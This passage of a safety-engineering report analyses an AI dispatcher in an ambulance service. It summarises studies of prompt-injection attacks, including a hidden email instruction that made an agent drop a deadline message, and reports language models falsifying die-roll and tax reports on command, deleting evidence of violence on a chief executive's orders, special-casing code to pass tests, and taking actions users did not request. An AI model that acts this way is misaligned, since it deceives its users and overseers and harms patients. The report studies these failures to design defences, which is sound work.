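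In terms of the control loop, a lie corrupts the dispatcher's process model. An injection can leave the agent's process model intact, with the correct location of every ambulance, but change what the agent does with it. Checking the facts of a call would therefore catch some lies but might miss an injection.

An attacker can also hide the text from people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used hidden text harmlessly to find bots among survey respondents. They added a request, in white letters on a white background, to name hazelnut as one's favourite ice cream. People couldn't see the request, so any respondent who mentioned hazelnut was probably a bot.

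### How often injections succeed

Two public competitions have measured how well AI agents resist such attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the first, which included attacks by the agent's own user as well as attacks through material the agent read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, which tested only attacks through material the agent read.

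| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The similar shares don't rule out progress by agents, because the two competitions used different models and tasks and the second had a stricter test of success. In the second, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing email contained an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, and the compromised agent then presented a normal-looking summary. A tricked employee can often describe what happened afterwards, such as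 a strange phone call, but someone investigating the agent would have to look for the cause in its logs.

Success rates in the second competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate may not discourage a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

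1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At q = 0.5%, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. At q = 8.5%, ten attempts give 59%. Both figures are probably too high for a real dispatch desk, because the contestants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models are also about a year old, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer ones.

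These percentages can't be compared directly with the share of employees who click on a link in a company's phishing test. A phishing test typically sends one message to many people, whereas the contestants could refine an attack on the same model until it worked. A human dispatcher who received a hundred versions of the same trick would soon recognise it and warn the others. An AI agent that begins each call with an empty context would handle the hundredth version with no record of the earlier ones, unless the service tracked failed attempts.

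### Dishonest orders

In experiments published in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues studied instructions from people entitled to give them. They tested whether people would ask a machine to cheat for them, and whether the machine would do it. The four main studies comprised 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

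The first two studies tested honesty. Each participant saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Other participants delegated the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

| How participants instructed the program | Share who were honest |
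|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to explicitly ask for it. The pattern was almost the same when delegation was optional. A manager who would never tell a dispatcher to falsify arrival times might be comfortable telling an AI agent to get the average response time below eight minutes.

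In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a person and one for an AI agent. They did not ask the AI for noticeably more cheating. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried out the instructions. The fourth study repeated this with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as "tax".

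| Task | People who complied fully with a fully dishonest request | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The people who refused gave up a bonus they would have earned for reporting what the writer wanted. The difference remained when people received instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for people. Köbis and colleagues suggest that cheating causes moral discomfort in people but not in machines.

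The tax results are less one-sided than they look in the table. When asked to be fully dishonest, people and GPT-4 each declared all the income in 35% of cases. But people compromised more often, declaring part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. A manager who ordered a human dispatcher to falsify every late arrival might therefore get half the records falsified, which is still bad but might leave inconsistencies for an auditor to find.

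Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. On the die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues then tried six guardrails by placing each of three messages either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. One message was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one stated that inaccurate reporting was dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting the die rolls under any circumstances.

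Any of the six guardrails made GPT-4 mostly honest on the die rolls. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the explicit prohibition came at the end of the user's request. Guardrails also helped in the tax task, and the prohibition worked best there too when placed at the end. A manager who wants false records is unlikely to add that prohibition, so the service would need software that added it automatically, and somebody would have to think of each kind of dishonesty in advance.

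### Graver orders and human obedience

More recent models vary widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told AI agents to monitor messages at a fictional bank, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee who had found evidence of fraud had gone to meet the chief executive and was now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then ordered the agent to delete the employee's messages.

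Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. Seven models deleted messages every time, and four never did. Overall, the agents obeyed in 105 of 160 runs. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. Rivasseau used only one scenario, and some of the models may have recognised it as a test, so the exact proportions mean little.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to cover up violence in all ten runs, although it had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model that refuses to hide a serious crime may still falsify small figures for its manager, so an ambulance service should test an AI dispatcher on the petty dishonesty that might tempt its own managers.

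People do not reliably resist wrongful orders. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes an experiment, published by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in 1963, in which an experimenter told 40 volunteers at Yale to give electric shocks to another person, who was really an actor. The volunteers believed they were helping with a study of learning. Milgram took their obedience as evidence of a deep-seated tendency that could override moral training. The people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments received written instructions from strangers online, but a dispatcher might find it much harder to refuse a manager standing beside the desk.

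*PAVE* (2026) mentions a rerun of Milgram's experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 took the volunteers' role and, like the original volunteers, gave escalating shocks when an authority told them to. Their training data probably included accounts of the original experiment, so the models may simply have reproduced a famous result.

### Changing the dispatcher itself

A manager can change how a human dispatcher works through training, new procedures or threats, and a criminal can offer a bribe. A dispatcher who takes a bribe knows it and may confess. But if someone rewrites an AI agent's instructions, the agent usually has no memory of the old ones, so it can't report the change.

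Rewriting an agent's instructions requires no technical skill. Any manager could have typed the standing orders given to Rivasseau's agents, which were to obey the chief executive and protect profits. Changing an agent's permissions is just as easy, and the Kiro outage at Amazon shows how much can depend on them.

Changing the weights takes more expertise but can change an agent's behavior more deeply. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave coding tasks to 44 model versions and counted how often they cheated, nearly always by writing a special case into the program. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, cheated in 70% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5, released two months later, cheated in 1.7%. The rate for OpenAI's models had risen in the spring, from 87% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with GPT-5.5. Threatening the agents with shutdown made little difference, as they cheated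 in 61% of runs overall, compared with 65% under no pressure.

No employer could change its staff's honesty that much in two months. The developers may not have intended all of these changes, but someone who controls the weights could presumably make a dispatcher dishonest on purpose. A service can question a human dispatcher's colleagues about a sudden change of character, but with an AI agent it would have to control who can change the instructions, permissions and model version, and log every change.

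### One trick at a hundred desks

A trick that works on one AI agent may work on every copy, for the same reason that copies share accidental errors, whereas an attacker who has fooled one human dispatcher has to start again with the next. If the vendor sells access to the model to the public, the attacker can also practise on another copy beforehand without the ambulance service knowing.

Using agents from several vendors gives only partial protection against attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. One attack template, with slight changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten weak models worked much less often on strong ones, and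 none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

An attack that works on one copy of a model may fail on another. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. That inconsistency offers little protection when many copies are in use, since an attack with a 50% chance of success against each of 100 copies would be expected to succeed against about 50.

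The reply is that a single update can repair every copy, whereas human dispatchers each have to read a warning, remember it and recognise the trick when it comes. The competition's organisers gave the companies the attacks that had worked on their models. On the collected attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time. That is a real improvement, but attackers had not yet had the chance to design new attacks for Gemini 3 Pro.

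A repair can also cause harm at every desk at once. Wu and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about fraud made their agents harder to deceive but less likely to complete tasks on legitimate websites. Similarly, a dispatcher that has learned to suspect hoaxes may hesitate over a genuine call from a child or someone who is drunk or confused. Before updating all 100 desks, the ambulance service would need to test the repaired agent on real emergencies that sound like hoaxes, as well as on the attack that prompted the repair.

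## Does a person checking an AI agent count as a second safeguard?

An ambulance service that doesn't trust an AI dispatcher to recall ambulances alone will probably put a supervisor over it. On a control diagram the supervisor is a second controller, so it looks as if two controllers must now go wrong before a dying patient loses an ambulance. The chance of that is

P(bad recall goes out) = P(agent proposes it) × P(supervisor approves it | agent proposes it).

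An analyst who treats the agent and its supervisor as independent safeguards replaces the last factor with the supervisor's ordinary error rate. This can be misleading, as the formula for joint misses showed for two AI agents. A supervisor has usually read the agent's proposal before forming an opinion, so their errors may be linked even though the supervisor is not a copy of the agent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

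| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced group went wrong on four in five bad suggestions, so taking 20% as their error rate would understate it by a factor of four.

This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A supervisor who approves a bad recall makes an error of commission. Errors of omission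 are harder to guard against, because if the agent fails to propose an ambulance for a dying patient, the supervisor has nothing to approve or reject.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to supervise machines. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the tasks he or she could not work out how to automate. The operators also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

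Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the automation for a long time may be a beginner again. The person taking over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a supervisor who has to judge one recall may have seconds. People are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

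Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and can presumably click "approve" on an AI agent's actions just as inattentively.

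Bainbridge's most serious objection is that owners install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. She called this an "impossible task" because the operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The problem gets worse as the automation improves. Suppose an AI dispatcher makes one bad proposal in 200 and a supervisor checks 20 proposals an hour. The supervisor will see, on average, fewer than one bad proposal per eight-hour shift. If the vendor improves the agent to one in 2,000, the supervisor will see one about every 12 shifts. Patients are still safer with the better agent, but probably not ten times safer, because the supervisor has had less practice at spotting its mistakes.

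### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

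People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a dispatcher's supervisor would.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The table converts the experiment's accuracy figures into error rates. The last column shows what the error rate would be if the person and the AI were independent safeguards and the final answer was wrong only when both would have been wrong alone.

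| Task | AI alone | People alone | Person with AI | Two independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 27% | 45% | 31% | 12% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 27% | 19% | 10% | 5% |

With the birds, checking removed well over half of the AI's errors, though fewer than we would expect if people's errors were independent of the AI's. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they removed. The formula at the start of this section omits these added errors because it counts only bad recalls a supervisor fails to stop, not good decisions a supervisor overrules.

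Doctors have also made poor use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

An ambulance service would have most reason to use an AI dispatcher if it were better than people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases a human decision-maker made results worse on average. But a safeguard can lower average accuracy and still be worth having. A supervisor who wrongly blocks four harmless recalls for every deadly one they stop would score badly in these experiments, and the service might gladly accept that trade. The experiments also predate today's AI agents.

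### Looking for planted errors

Newer studies have planted errors in an agent's work and counted how many of the errors people caught. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Some programs had a silent defect, which the automatic tests did not detect, and the participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

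Participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed, so a manager could not have found the bad checks by asking them how sure they were.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive actions. When an AI model reviewed the actions instead, it let through about six percentage points more.

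Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

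In these three studies, a third or more of the work contained planted errors, so the reviewers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone supervising a good AI dispatcher. Real supervisors might therefore catch a smaller share of errors. But they might also take more care than the reviewers, whose tasks were simulated and put no patient's life at risk.

A trial in real clinics found less sign of deference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received help from a chatbot, and did little better than chance. This tests whether doctors copied the chatbot, not whether they would have caught its mistakes. The doctors also had the patient in front of them, unlike a supervisor reviewing proposals on a screen.

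### When the evidence comes from the agent

Suppose a caller describes a collapsed man who is gasping, and the AI dispatcher mistakes this for normal breathing. It writes "patient breathing, now comfortable" in its summary and proposes a recall. A supervisor who reads only the summary will approve the recall, however alert they are, because it is sensible if the summary is true. Their second process model, of the automation, may include the fact that the agent sometimes makes this mistake, but nothing on the screen shows that it has done so this time.

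*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example of this from a study in which 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log when it listed three items as added to the basket, although the basket in the browser held only two. On another task, comparing aquarium ticket prices, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

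A longer log would not obviously help. Participants found the existing one wordy and repetitive, and it could not show them sources the agent had never opened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the agent while it works.

Leveson's advice to give supervisors information directly from the sensors applies here too. If the call details, the ambulance positions and the proposal all come through the agent, one error can mislead both controllers. Direct access to the call recording or the crew would give the supervisor a chance to discover the error.

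### When the agent is convincing

Even a supervisor with access to the recording may not use it if the proposal comes with a good explanation. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study often justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. People found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps than with either of two other summaries of its work.

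The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few participants. Still, a service that judged the display by how much its supervisors liked it could easily make the wrong choice.

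Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which they did so when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, the supervisor can easily check the explanation "The caller rang back to cancel" against the service's record of the second call. The supervisor would have to assess the patient again to check "The overall picture suggests a minor complaint", though it may sound just as sensible.

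People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether the advice helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

### Fifty proposals an hour

A supervisor with good information and a sceptical mind still needs time. If each check takes m minutes and the agents make n proposals an hour, the share that one supervisor can examine is

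60 / (n × m),

up to a maximum of 100%. In the table below, each desk makes ten proposals an hour. The figures are invented, and they assume that the supervisor takes no breaks.

| Desks | Proposals per hour | Read the summary (1 minute) | Listen to the call (3 minutes) | Ring the caller or crew (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 100 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
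| 100 | 1,000 | 6% | 2% | 1.2% |

With five desks, the service could truthfully report that a person had approved every proposal, but that person would have had time only to read what the agent wrote. If the supervisor instead listened to a random 40% of the calls and caught 80% of the bad proposals from those calls, 68% of all bad proposals would still go through.

Three minutes may be optimistic. In the 2024 trial, doctors given a language model took nearly nine minutes per case. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

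The service could make every proposal wait for approval, but then the check would itself endanger patients. At 50 proposals an hour and three minutes each, the queue grows by 30 an hour, so after the first hour a new proposal would have to wait 90 minutes. Queues form even when the supervisor can keep up. If proposals arrive at random and keep the supervisor busy for a fraction b of the time, queueing theory gives an average wait of

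b × m / (2(1 − b))

before a check begins. For 16 proposals an hour at three minutes each, b is 0.8 and the average wait is six minutes. For a patient whose heart has stopped, this delay could turn a correct decision into UCA-3, an ambulance sent too late.

Asking the supervisor fewer questions does not guarantee better answers. Yan had another group set rules in advance, each of which allowed a type of action, forbade it or required the agent to ask. The average number of questions fell from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who judged every action. The group that set rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

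Checking a small sample of calls helps the service to stop a common-cause failure, though too late for the first patients. A supervisor who listens to 20 calls an hour across 100 desks protects hardly any individual patient. But if an update introduces a fault that affects 5% of proposals, and the supervisor recognises it 80% of the time, the chance of noticing it is about 56% in the first hour and 91% within three.

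### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch first responders, according to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

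- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

The rules for this class of system apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. The technical standards that should help developers comply are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

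Article 14 addresses several of the problems in the experiments, but awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy if doctors were still vulnerable to it after 20 hours of training. The article sets no minimum time for a check and no share of errors that the overseer must catch. A supervisor who can override every proposal but has only one minute to consider each could still become a moral crumple zone.

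The last requirement is hard for a dispatch centre to meet. Stopping a machine tool usually makes it safe, but patients keep ringing after someone stops an AI dispatcher. The centre is then safe only if people can take over the calls immediately, and they may be out of practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the result separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because two supervisors who read the same summary of a call would probably make the same mistake.

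### When a check adds protection

A supervisor adds most by finding errors that the agents would miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. But the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, whereas the person checked whether the results made physical sense. At a dispatch desk, a supervisor who caught one bad recall in eight could still be valuable if no other check would have caught it. The supervisor might hear gasping on the recording, for example, or know that a bridge is closed.

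*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people rely less on an AI's answer if they have to decide before they see it. A supervisor could listen to a call, choose a response and only then open the agent's proposal. This takes about as long as doing the dispatcher's job, so the service has to choose which proposals to check this way.

Recalls are a good choice for checking. If five desks together propose four recalls an hour, a five-minute check of each takes the supervisor 20 minutes. The ambulance can keep driving towards its patient during the check, but it remains unavailable to anyone else. The supervisor could spend part of the remaining 40 minutes taking calls without the agent, much as Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

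The supervisor's decision also has to take effect before the ambulance crew receives a command. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen, Germany. An automatic system gave one crew an instruction, and an air traffic controller gave them a different one almost immediately afterwards. The crew followed the controller, who was wrong. A supervisor who radios a correction after the agent has recalled an ambulance could also leave its crew with conflicting instructions.

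Feary and Roth also warn against treating people only as the weak link. After the 2011 tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima nuclear plant, the written procedures no longer applied, and the operators used car batteries to get readings from their instruments. A flood that disabled the dispatch centre's maps might require similar improvisation. This is a reason to have capable people on duty, but it doesn't show that they will catch a mistake that looks plausible on an ordinary night.

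Practice with known errors may help supervisors on ordinary nights. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though by then they were also more familiar with the work. Their alertness may not last, since they caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often on purpose would lead operators to distrust it, so a service might do better to plant errors in simulated calls that supervisors know are exercises.

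Such exercises would also let the analysts estimate the second factor in the formula. If a supervisor stops 60 of 100 planted bad recalls, that factor is about 40%, even if the same supervisor, working alone, would make a bad recall on only 2% of calls. The factor may be higher on real shifts, since people look harder when they know they are being tested. The analysts should also count how many good recalls the supervisor blocks.

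## How to analyse a role that a person or an AI agent may fill

The table of unsafe control actions shows the ambulance service that a bad recall may kill a patient. It doesn't show whether to prevent one by changing a rota, a vendor's contract or an AI agent's instructions, because that depends on who or what fills the role. The procedure below keeps the shared role and adds the missing information in seven steps.

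Parts of this method come from published work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a formal way to write loss scenarios. Rismani and colleagues turned their case studies into a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems, and Hong and colleagues used a modified STPA to design controllers for software that contains machine learning. None of these works compares a person with an AI agent in the same job, so the steps that make this comparison are a new synthesis.

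| Step | What the analysts do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find unsafe control actions by role | STPA |
| 2 | Record six facts about each possible occupant | New synthesis |
| 3 | Write loss scenarios for each occupant | Thomas and Rismani and colleagues; the split by occupant is new |
| 4 | Swap the occupant and list the constraints that lose support | New synthesis |
| 5 | Treat one model in two roles as one possible cause of failure | New synthesis, from research on common-cause failure |
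| 6 | Give each duty to a person or organisation able to change the outcome | Partly Rismani and colleagues |
| 7 | Repeat when the model, prompt or permissions change | Rismani and colleagues and Hong and colleagues; the list of triggers is new |

### Step 1: start from the role

The four unsafe control actions found earlier for the dispatcher apply whether a person or an AI agent fills the role. Most of what follows concerns UCA-2, in which the dispatcher recalls an ambulance on its way to a patient in danger of death when no other ambulance can arrive in time.

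A new occupant may also bring new commands. An AI agent that can text callers might start advising some of them to drive to hospital, which the service's human dispatchers never did. The analysts would then add a row:

UCA-5: Dispatcher tells a caller to drive a patient in danger of death to hospital when an ambulance could reach the patient in time [H-1]

The entry names the role, so it also applies to any person who later takes over the desk and finds the "text caller" button.

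### Step 2: a record for each occupant

Suppose the service has 100 desks and is choosing between its current staff and one vendor's AI agent. The analysts answer the same six questions about each option.

| Question | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it? | The dispatcher and the service | A named manager at the service, and the vendor under its contract |
| What does it share with other occupants? | A training course, a written protocol and the same screens | Weights, instructions and data feeds, with the agent at every other desk |
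| Who can write to its inputs? | Callers, crews, hospitals and managers | The same people, plus anyone whose text reaches its context, such as whoever edits notes on the map |
| Who can change it? | Managers, over weeks, through training and procedures | The vendor, by an update; anyone at the service who can edit its instructions or permissions, in minutes |
| How fast and in how many copies does it act? | One copy, about ten calls an hour | 100 copies, about 1,000 calls an hour in all |
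| How does the service stop it? | A colleague takes over the desk | A manager withdraws its permission to send commands, and people take over the calls |

It is useful to write "unknown" when the analysts can't find an answer, because a later reader may assume a blank cell means there was nothing to report. For example, a vendor may not disclose who can alter its safety filters, or whether it tells customers when somebody does. The service can demand this information in the contract, or give the agent fewer permissions until it finds out.

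### Step 3: loss scenarios for each occupant

Thomas's method divides the causes of an unsafe control action into four classes. Applied to UCA-2, they are:

- **Unsafe controller behaviour.** The dispatcher recalls the ambulance although the information it receives correctly shows the danger.
- **Unsafe feedback.** The patient is in danger, but the information does not show it.
- **Unsafe control path.** The dispatcher does not recall the ambulance, but the crew receives a recall anyway.
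- **Unsafe process behaviour.** No recall reaches the crew, but the ambulance turns back as if one had.

Whether a person or an AI agent fills the role matters most in the first two classes. If the ambulance turns back because of a flooded road, it makes little difference which of them sent it, so the analysts can usually write the last two classes once for both.

When a controller behaves unsafely, Thomas has the analysts ask why it would make that decision. They look at its responsibilities, how it decides, its beliefs, how it updates them, its current state, and any other inputs it receives. For each of these, they must consider both causes in which something has failed and causes in which everything works as designed. The method overlaps with France's extension for human controllers, but it is meant for every kind of controller.

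Here are four scenarios for the person and four for the AI agent, all behind UCA-2.

| | Why the dispatcher recalls the ambulance | Where the cause lies | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Eleven hours into a shift, the dispatcher does not notice that the screen has changed from "breathing" to "not breathing" | Updating beliefs | Shorter shifts, and an alarm when a patient gets worse |
| P-2 | The dispatcher hears the patient gasping and takes it for breathing | Updating beliefs | Training with recordings of gasping |
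| P-3 | A manager at the desk demands an ambulance for a visiting minister, and the dispatcher gives in | Other inputs | A written right to refuse |
| P-4 | Ambulance 7 is usually free by two o'clock, and the dispatcher counts on it tonight | Beliefs | Crews report when they expect to finish |
| A-1 | The transcript leaves out the gasping, so the agent reads about a man who has fainted | Feedback | Give the agent the sound as well |
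| A-2 | Another caller's text contains an order to recall Ambulance 4, and the agent obeys it | Other inputs | Test the agent against such texts |
| A-3 | A manager has told the agent to keep the average response time below eight minutes, so it abandons a distant patient for two nearby ones | Responsibilities | A second person approves new instructions |
| A-4 | On a busy night, the details of the call have dropped out of the agent's context | Current state | Reload the call record before every recall |

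P-2 and A-1 begin with the same gasping patient but belong to different classes. The person hears the gasp and misinterprets it, whereas the agent never receives the sound, so teaching the agent about gasping would not help. This can happen without any component failing. Transcription software designed to write down only words is meeting its specification when it records a gasp as a blank. Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to teach analysts to look for such cases. The lander's sensors were supposed to respond to vibration, so analysts should ask what else could make its legs vibrate in the air.

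### One lock, eight scenarios

Thomas also has analysts look for broad solutions before they refine the causes. An obvious one here is the lock suggested earlier, where the dispatch software blocks the recall of an ambulance from a life-threatening call until another is on its way.

The lock would stop six of the eight scenarios (P-1, P-3, P-4, A-2, A-3 and A-4), because in those the call record still marks the patient as in danger, whatever the dispatcher believes or wants. Analysts who wrote only "dispatcher" could easily have thought of the lock, which is a point in favour of the uniform model. The lock fails in P-2 and A-1, because nobody has recognised the danger and the call has no such mark. Those two scenarios need different remedies for the person and the agent.

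The lock also fails if the dispatcher can remove the mark, since a caller who can get the agent to recall an ambulance can perhaps get it to downgrade the call first. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes closing such gaps by adapting STPA to derive requirements for an AI agent, then turning them into rules that separate software enforces whenever the agent tries to use a tool. Its example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting and, in doing so, reveals the user's medical appointment to a colleague.

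Their rules are of four kinds, which might look like this for the dispatcher:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbid | Recalling an ambulance from a life-threatening call with no other on its way |
| Require | A call back to the patient after every recall |
| Allow without asking | Recalling an ambulance from a minor call to send it to a life-threatening one |
| Ask a person | Lowering the urgency of an open call |

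Doshi and colleagues tested a model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no leaks in the limited-length sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule events and email the participants. The researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's actions.

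An ambulance service could not get the same guarantee. The label "life-threatening" rests on a judgement about what a frightened caller has said, so it deserves less confidence than the label "private" on a calendar entry. The calendar design also lets developers mark some information as untrusted and keep it away from sensitive tools. Information from callers would count as untrusted, but nearly every legitimate recall depends on it.

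### Prompts for the manager's loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* has a table that links characteristics of AI to loss scenarios. Analysts can use it as a list of prompts when they run out of ideas. The controller in the table is always a person, so the table suits the manager who oversees the AI dispatcher better than the dispatcher's own control loop.

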